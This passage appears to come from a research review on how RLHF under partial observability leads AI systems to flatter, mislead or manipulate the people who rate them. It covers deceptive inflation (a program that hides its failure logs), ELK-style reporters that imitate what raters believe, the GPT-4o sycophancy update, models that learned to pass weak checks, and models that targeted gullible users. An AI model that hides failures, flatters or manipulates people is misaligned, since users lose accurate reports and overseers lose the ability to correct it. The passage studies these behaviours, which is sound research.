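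Real response times from chatbot raters have been less useful. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranked each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trained a reward model to treat faster choices as stronger preferences. With simulated response times, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data as the standard method, but it performed poorly with real times from 227 raters of chatbot answers. Those raters also wrote justifications and filled in other ratings, which may have obscured how long they spent choosing.

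Agreement between four raters worked better as a measure of strength, raising the score on a standard test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement, like the votes, can mislead when raters miss a difference. If all four miss the dust and choose at random, they will often split two against two, and the method will treat the rooms as nearly the same.

Gaze is more direct evidence, because it can show that a rater never looked at a paragraph. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reports an eye-tracking study of 24 people judging chatbot answers, which found that they read the answers they preferred differently from the others. A learner could treat a paragraph that nobody looked at as one that nobody has judged. It could not assume that a rater had properly judged every paragraph they did look at, because a person can look at a false claim without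 noticing anything wrong.

A program could also estimate which votes to distrust. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge how likely it is that a cognitive bias led the rater to the chosen answer, and give suspect votes less weight. They tested this on simulated votes, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. The resulting model chose unbiased answers more often than one trained without the adjustment. The approach depends on the judge recognising the rater's mistake. On the larger of their two datasets, the judge was consistently wrong about some biases, and they corrected it with 20 labelled examples of each bias. Giving a vote less weight also does not show which answer was better.

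### Asking differently and helping people look

Developers can instead change the question they ask. Christiano and colleagues let their raters answer "can't compare". This lets raters flag differences they know they can't judge, but someone who doesn't suspect there is dust under the rug will call the rooms equally clean. Kaufmann and colleagues also used raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear, but the gain was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

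More specific questions should work better. Questions like "Is there dust under the rug?" and "Is the dose correct?" direct the teacher's attention to the right place. But developers have to know what to ask about, and the most worrying faults are those nobody has thought of. Showing each pair in both orders can cancel a tendency to pick the first option by default, but it doesn't make the teacher pay more attention.

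Helping raters look is the most promising reply, because it changes attention without changing the options. Suppose people vote on two rooms after a glance, and then other people vote on the same rooms after someone has lifted the rugs in both. If the default stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison:

$$\text{log odds}_{\text{helped}} - \text{log odds}_{\text{glance}} = (\beta_{\text{helped}} - \beta_{\text{glance}})\,\Delta$$

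As long as the help increases attention, the votes move towards the better room. If the split goes from 50% to 90%, voters had been missing a real difference. If it stays at 50%, either the rooms are about equally good or the help didn't increase attention. No number of votes collected in only one way can show this. Xing judges help for raters by how far it raises attention on the comparisons that matter, and lists experiments on such help as a next step.

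The help must not favour either option. If an AI assistant points out faults only in the answer it rates lower, it would change the teacher's default as well as their attention, and votes might then shift towards the worse answer.

A decisive experiment would use some pairs of chatbot answers known to be equally good and others in which one answer contains a planted error, either obvious or hard to find. One group of raters would judge the pairs at normal speed while the researchers recorded response times and gaze. Another group would judge the same pairs with ample time and help checking both answers. The researchers could use the planted errors to measure how much the help had raised attention, which would make an unchanged vote easier to interpret.

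The researchers could then take the pairs that split the first group evenly and test whether time and gaze predicted which of them would no longer get an even split in the second group. If time and gaze did predict this, developers could record both for all their raters and pay for careful checking only where the records looked suspicious. If not, developers would have to help people examine a sample of evenly split pairs, starting with those where a missed fault would do the most harm.

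## What maximising approval leads to when the teacher sees only part of the outcome

A teacher who sees only part of an outcome has to guess the rest. An owner who finds a clean floor assumes the dust is in the bin, and presses "good" partly for that reason. A learner that maximises approval will therefore favour actions that lead its teacher to believe things went well, whether or not they did. Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out the consequences for RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). One of their examples is ChatGPT, whose users rate answers without seeing the web pages it read to write them.

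### Judged value and true value

In their theory, the learner's actions lead to some sequence of events $s$, which has a true value $G(s)$ to the teacher. The teacher sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each sequence of events that might have happened. The judged value of $s$ is the average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

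Suppose a successful software installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0, and an owner who finds an empty log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded. The owner will then judge any installation that leaves an empty log to be worth 0.9, even if it failed.

Lang and colleagues assume that the teacher compares outcomes by the Bradley–Terry formula, using judged values. Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if the teacher had seen everything. So with unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the judged value $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and ideal training produces the policy with the highest average judged value. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model.

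Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average judged value. The teacher can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues measure two errors:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)\big], \qquad \bar E^-(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

The overestimation error $\bar E^+$ is the average amount by which the teacher overrates what happened, counting zero whenever they don't overrate it. The underestimation error $\bar E^-$ is the corresponding average for underrating.

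### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if it increases the teacher's overestimation and looks better as a result:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It shows overjustification if it reduces the teacher's underestimation but does worse in fact:

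$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Neither definition requires intentions, so a very simple program can meet both. Overjustification leaves the teacher better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with their adviser. The student could describe the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If they spend the whole hour describing how much they did, the adviser knows more about the past week but has no time to help with the next one.

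As an example of deceptive inflation, suppose a program installs software for its owner and succeeds 60% of the time. An honest version reports every result. It scores 0.6 on average, and its owner rates it at 0.6. Another version hides its failures by switching off all messages, which lowers its average score by 0.05, to 0.55. But a trusting owner, who sees no errors, rates every attempt at 0.9.

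The hidden failures account for nearly all the difference. A failed attempt is worth −0.05, so the owner overrates it by 0.95. This happens 40% of the time, which makes the overestimation error 0.38. A successful attempt is worth 0.95, so the owner underrates it slightly, and the underestimation error is 0.03. A learner that maximises approval will switch off the messages whenever its owner values an empty log at more than 0.6.

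Overjustification requires a more sceptical owner. Suppose the program normally prints only errors, so a success leaves the log empty, and the owner thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the program succeeded or that it skipped the job. The owner judges each success at 0.5 and each failure at 0, which averages 0.3, while the true average is 0.6. The program could instead print a long report each time, which the owner would rather not read. If the report lowers the true average by 0.1, both the true average and the owner's judgement are 0.5. The underestimation error falls from 0.3 to 0, but the owner is worse off by 0.1.

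Lang and colleagues simulated a similar choice with an artificial evaluator. The learner skipped the installation when the evaluator assigned a 90% probability to silence meaning success, and chose the long report when that probability was 10%.

### Why at least one of them must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy has the highest judged value but isn't truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They measure these relative to a truly best policy that doesn't have the highest judged value. They also assume that what happened fully determines what the teacher sees.

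The proof starts from the fact that overestimation minus underestimation is always the judged value minus the true value. On average, therefore,

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The best-looking policy has a higher judged value than the truly best one and a lower true value, so its judged value minus its true value is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the best-looking policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best one. If it has more overestimation, it is a case of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If it has less underestimation, it is a case of overjustification, because it also does worse. In the example with hidden failures, the difference rises from 0 for the truly best policy to 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 for the best-looking one, which equals its overestimation of 0.38 minus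 its underestimation of 0.03.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is hard to dispute but limited. It doesn't quantify the teacher's loss, and it doesn't apply if the best-looking policy is also the best. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the learner chooses the best action although the teacher overrates it, and others in which it chooses a poor action that the teacher underrates. The theorem also assumes a perfect maximiser, so only experiments can show whether real training finds the policies such a maximiser would choose.

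The learner may also conceal things that aren't its fault. In another example, the starting situation is sometimes bad by chance. A learner that maximises approval gives up some true value to hide a bad start or reveal a good one.

Judging more carefully wouldn't always help either. Suppose actions B and C usually look the same to the teacher, but C is better. Occasionally, though, C leads to the same result as action A, which is worse and looks different. If the teacher prefers the look that B and C share, a learner trained by standard RLHF picks B, because B produces that look every time. If the teacher prefers the look of A, the learner picks A, so either way it never picks C.

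### A teacher who knows about the hiding

An owner who knew that the program always switches off its messages would learn nothing from an empty log. They would value every attempt at 0.55, because they know that the program succeeds 60% of the time and loses 0.05 for hiding the messages.

| Program and owner | True value | Judged value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
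| Hides failures, trusting owner | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Hides failures, owner who knows | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The owner who knows still misjudges every attempt, overrating each failure by 0.6 and underrating each success by 0.4, but these errors cancel out on average. The honest program now looks better, so maximising approval leads to honesty.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the teacher knows the learner's policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly, then $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ for every policy. The teacher judges each observation by the average value of the cases that produce it, so the average of those judgements over all observations, $J_{\text{obs}}$, equals the average value of the policy, $J$.

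The failure depends on the teacher's beliefs staying the same when the learner's policy changes. Raters may have learned from an earlier version of a program that an empty log usually means success, and keep believing it as training makes the program hide its errors. New comparisons would help only if the raters knew about the change, which they can't learn from the logs. A teacher who fully knew the policy could give correct feedback without looking at anything, but Lang and colleagues call such knowledge unrealistic.

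### When a model of the teacher's beliefs is enough

If the teacher's beliefs can't follow the policy, the learner could take those beliefs into account when it interprets approval. Lang and colleagues ask how much a learner can find out this way if it knows the teacher's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. It can recover the true values up to a constant, except for any change $G'$ that averages out to zero under every belief the teacher forms:

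$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

The ambiguity is the set of ways the values can change without changing the approval at all. It includes only changes that could come from giving each situation a reward and adding up the rewards over time.

Suppose an owner thinks a log is equally likely to come from event X or event Y, and rates it 5. Both events may be worth 5, or X may be worth 10 and Y nothing, or the reverse. The ambiguity disappears if the owner also rates another log 8 and thinks it is 80% likely to come from X. Only values of 10 for X and 0 for Y fit both ratings. One of Lang and colleagues' examples works this way, with the same hidden events mixed in different proportions.

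In the software installation example with the long report, the evaluator's comparisons are enough to determine the true values. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the program had switched off error messages, so the comparisons reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. Even a learner with a perfect model of the owner's beliefs could conclude that success with the messages off is very valuable, and keep them off. In some other cases, a set of values that fits all the approval leads to worse behaviour than maximising approval would.

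The researchers tested the method in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the goal was still ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the learner's success to luck.

A real learner would have only an approximate model of the teacher's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in this model causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. But the error in the values can be much larger when the situation is close to ambiguous. Suppose the learner underestimates by one percentage point how likely the owner thinks X is, given the second log. If the owner thinks 81% and the learner assumes 80%, the learner infers values of about 10.2 and −0.2 instead of 10 and 0. If the owner thinks 52% and the learner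 assumes 51%, it infers 15 and −5.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how a mistake about how the world works distorts the beliefs a learner calculates, and through them the reward it learns from comparisons.

Lang and Forré describe beliefs by features because people don't hold probabilities for every possible sequence of events. As in the example of lifting the rug once, the teacher doesn't have to notice a hidden fault every time. If an engineer reviewing code misses one security vulnerability but notices another, a learner can still work out how much the engineer dislikes vulnerabilities, provided it knows which one the engineer noticed.

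Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. For example, a learner needs a child's reactions to four stories to work out how much she likes four features, including scariness and moral lessons. If the learner already knows that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons equally, and vice versa, three stories are enough.

Lang and Forré propose using a richer model in place of the exact one, but the richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity. They have some reason to hope that a large AI model could supply the richer model. Researchers have found that they can use simple weighted sums to translate the internal activity of language models into concepts people understand, and the theory requires a translation of this kind. The translation would have to reproduce people's mistaken beliefs as well as their concepts.

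### Reporting the truth or what the rater would believe

If the learner knows that the installation failed, the owner could ask it. But someone has to train the learner to answer, and that training also depends on what people can see.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI system protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video people like. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the diamond will be gone. The designers therefore add a question-answering part, the reporter, and train it on simple cases where people are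 sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms, so it reports that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, so it reports that the diamond is safe. In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score.

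Predictable mistakes by the raters favour the simulator. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty, and always misses one kind of bug, which occurs in 20 of them. A truthful reporter agrees with 980 labels, while the simulator, which predicts the engineer's opinion, can agree with all 1,000. If the researchers remove the 20 mislabelled pieces, the two reporters tie, so the labels still give no reason to prefer the truthful one. Random mistakes wouldn't help the simulator, because it couldn't predict them.

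Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one to which the system itself assigns the highest probability. If evaluators make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, then every system that does as well as possible on the training objective in all circumstances is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator.

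The theorem about perfect feedback assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that do equally well in training. Real methods do favour some, because some solutions are easier for a neural network to learn. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against simulators, but doesn't show that they are likely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the honest reporter, because the system already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They reject any method for which they can imagine one plausible failure, because they want a method that still works for systems far more capable than people.

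"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" applies this standard to several ways of improving the labels. For instance, a trusted person could operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. If there are a hundred software flaws to exploit, the operator knows which one they used, but an observer may never think of it. These labels would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who patiently checks all hundred flaws. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

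*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements from several levels of oversight and tells the model which level applies. Unlike ordinary training, this gives the model some evidence of how judgements change as evaluators see more. Once the model is in use, people ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. But none of the evaluators in training are ideal, so the model could still learn to imitate a very good evaluator who has the blind spots they all share.

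Friedl and colleagues' result covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. They suggest that developers could also examine its internal workings and use what they find as feedback. This might distinguish a translator from a simulator that gives the same answers, if the developers can recognise the difference.

### Whether better tools would close the gap

The teacher doesn't need to see everything for approval to work well. Suppose that with good tools, the teacher's average judgement of every policy is within some amount $\delta$ of its true value. The best-looking policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a judged value at least as high as that of the truly best policy $\pi^*$, and each of the two judgements is off by at most $\delta$, so

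$$J(\pi_{\text{obs}}) \ge J(\pi^*) - 2\delta$$

If the tools reduce the error to 0.02, maximising approval leaves the teacher at most 0.04 worse off. Evaluators would still make some mistakes, so maximising their approval would not guarantee an honest reporter, but for many purposes the loss would be too small to matter. This is the best argument for continuing to train on approval while improving the evaluators, and it doesn't require a model of anyone's beliefs.

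There is some evidence that tools can help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Two AI systems argued for opposite answers, and a person decided between them. People moved towards the correct answer more reliably after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. The size of the effect depended on people's prior beliefs.

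AI help can also mislead raters, as it did in two cases from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). In one, a user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to say which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same four points, but the preferred one ended by asking about a film the user had seen. Three raters without help all chose correctly, while three with AI help all chose the other reply, which had a generic introduction and conclusion. Two AI models also chose that reply, and one of them described the question about the film as out of place. The study presents these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often help does harm.

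A more basic difficulty is that the bound has to hold for every policy the learner might find. Tools may be accurate to within 0.02 on ordinary work and much less accurate on work that training has selected because it looks good. Something like this happened to Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector when a new learner trained against it. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras in the SmartVault is sensible and might be enough, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the system learns to get round them.

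To test the argument, researchers would need to train learners on the approval of people who have the tools, since checking the tools on a fixed set of examples would miss this effect. The task could be writing software, with a thorough set of hidden tests to measure true success. One group of raters would see only a log, another would also have tools for inspecting the code, and a third would have the tools and plenty of time. Researchers would train a separate learner on each group's approval and track the gap between judged and true success throughout training. They would repeat the experiment with more capable learners. If better tools made the gap small and it stayed small with longer training and stronger learners, there would be a good case for relying on them. If the gap opened up again each time, the tools would only be delaying the problem.

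The same experiment could show whether the learners report the truth. The researchers would plant bugs that even the best-equipped raters miss, then ask each learner whether the code is correct. A learner that said yes might have missed the bug too. But if it also correctly predicted that the program would crash on a certain input, it would be reporting what the raters would believe.

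## Whether trained systems learn to mislead or manipulate the people who rate them

One early case shows that real training can discover the deceptive behaviour that a perfect maximiser of approval would choose, though it won't necessarily do so. Lang and Forré start with this case, which comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), where a simulated robot hand only seemed to be holding a ball. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

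The raters approved because they formed a false belief, even though this training did not require the hand's controller to represent that anyone was watching.

Worries about language models trained on approval combine three claims. The mildest is that the models learn what pleases raters, such as praise and agreement. A stronger claim is that they learn what misleads raters, so that people accept more wrong work as right. The strongest is that they learn to change raters' opinions or choices, or to pick out people who are easily influenced and treat them differently. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object supports the claim about misleading, but it is a single anecdote. It doesn't support the strongest claim, because the raters' wishes stayed the same throughout.

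### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a system that learned to please comes from ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

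OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

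A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.06 higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of the pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was using users' approval to check a model trained partly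 on users' approval.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, planned an optional trial phase for some releases, and said it would publish the known limitations of each update.

Another planned change was to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if people come to regret listening to flattery, but it would also increase the learner's incentive to influence what users later approve of.

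Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Lowe took OpenAI's May account to mean that the company had never used such a reward before. OpenAI's earlier account describes thumbs data as a normal part of training, so it isn't clear how new the reward was.

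The update is good evidence that training can make a model flatter real people on a large scale, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and neither account includes a comparison with a version trained without the new signal.

### How approval training amplifies flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, try to isolate the cause. Researchers use the word sycophancy for flattery and unearned agreement, and this study concerns agreement with a user's false belief. It starts from a known result about RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by an amount that grows with the answer's reward:

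$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $k$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and the rewards for agreeing and for correcting it differ by 1.

| Push towards reward, $k$ | Agrees, if agreement scores higher | Agrees, if correction scores higher |
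|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

The same training can therefore increase flattery or nearly remove it, depending on which answer the reward model scores higher. It can't create flattery where there was none, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

The reward model learns from the raters' choices whether to favour agreement. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits those choices, the model gives agreeing answers a higher reward on average exactly when the average log odds of raters choosing them are positive. This can fail even if most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers, each with one that agrees and one that corrects. In nine pairs, 60% prefer the agreeing answer, but in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous, only 1% do. The average log odds are then about −0.1,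 so the model gives correcting answers a slightly higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction of it. They used questions with known answers and had the user suggest a wrong one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

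The correcting answer therefore scored higher than the agreeing one on most questions, but not on a large minority of them. The researchers had instructed a model to write both kinds of answer, so the exact share might differ for answers a model gives without such instructions.

The theory suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the table's example, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at 20% for every value of $k$. But developers would need a program that reliably detects agreement, and a model in training might learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

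Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, Shapira and colleagues expect more flattery from models trained on users' ratings of answers to their own questions than from models trained on independent raters' ratings. They haven't tested this. Such a difference would help explain the GPT-4o update, since ChatGPT users who press the thumbs buttons are rating answers to their own questions.

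Comparisons also show which answer is better but not why, so training can reinforce an unwanted trait that tends to accompany better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering* with models they had built for the purpose.

### How people rate flattery, and whether newer models do it less

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who gave advice on the same questions. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than the people did. On questions taken from 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

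In one of the study's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the rest to a version that disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends than the others.

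Across the three experiments, people rated flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective, fair or honest, so their approval was probably sincere. But their approval was a poor guide to what they would have wanted if they had known how readily the chatbot took people's side.

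The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral answers as mild support. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism. Flattery may also affect some decisions less than others. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested chatbots made more flattering than usual and found that even these did not polarise people's choices.

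In that study, all the models gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. Flattery rose slightly across models released since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average flattery scores in three successive generations of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48.

The latest models still flatter. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight in longer conversations and found failure rates from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the rate from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it also made the models colder. In conversations that tested for coldness, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. The models can flatter less, but developers haven't found a setting that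 removes the flattery and keeps the warmth.

Flattery is also more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found flattery in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users can rarely check the answers they get on these two subjects, and they often hope for a particular answer.

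### Wen and colleagues on misleading answers

How flattering an answer is doesn't show whether it is misleading. To show that training makes a model more misleading, researchers have to check whether people accept more of its wrong work after training than before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run their own tests.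 In both tasks, the judges earned more money for correct judgements.

These people judged the model's work before and after training, but the training used automatic substitutes for them. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the data set, and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

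Approval rose in all three versions, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns of the table cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
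| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the work was no better, which looks like the deceptive inflation that the theory predicts. With the first reward model, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they hadn't become lazier.

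The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its programs were harder to read and better at passing the simple tests people wrote. In one example, a wrong program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it typically failed the evaluator's first test.

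As a control, the researchers rewarded other models for being correct. Those models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The failed replication

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to extend this study and found problems in its code. They describe these in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the blog of ICLR, the conference that had published the paper. In the question task, the software cut each passage so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It gave the reward models none of the passage. The learner usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check answers against the passage, so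 training could reward only arguments that sounded good. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both the learner and the reward model the whole passage. They also used a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original study. When they went back to shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model as well as on the shortened passages.

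Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that widely used training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that people might disagree about which deception counts as intended.

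Their point about raters is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the learner, since a chatbot that answers questions about a document can usually read the document. In the corrected experiment, the learner could earn more reward by being right, and it did.

The critics didn't repeat the part of the study that involved people. After their training, the model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has checked whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. They also examined only one of the three versions. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original study. It shows that a learner can learn to pass the checks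 people usually make without solving the problem, but the study doesn't show that RLHF normally makes models more misleading.

### Williams and colleagues on manipulation

Carroll also helped lead the main experiment on manipulation, and the critique accepts that training on users' feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn thumbs-ups from users simulated by language models. In each round, the learner talked to many users, who rated its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the algorithm made the approved kinds of answer more likely. The main learner was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The researchers gave it four kinds of conversation.

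| Conversation | What earned approval | What the learner came to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | Claim success, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a first risky step, such as smoking | A user who took the step and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
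| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Before this training, the learner behaved well in most of these conversations, although it often agreed with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then made most users approve of good advice and only a few approve of encouragement to do harm. Even when only 2% of users approved of such encouragement, the learner came to encourage those users to do harm and advise the others properly. The users' descriptions of themselves contained clues, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect didn't require a description that called the user gullible.

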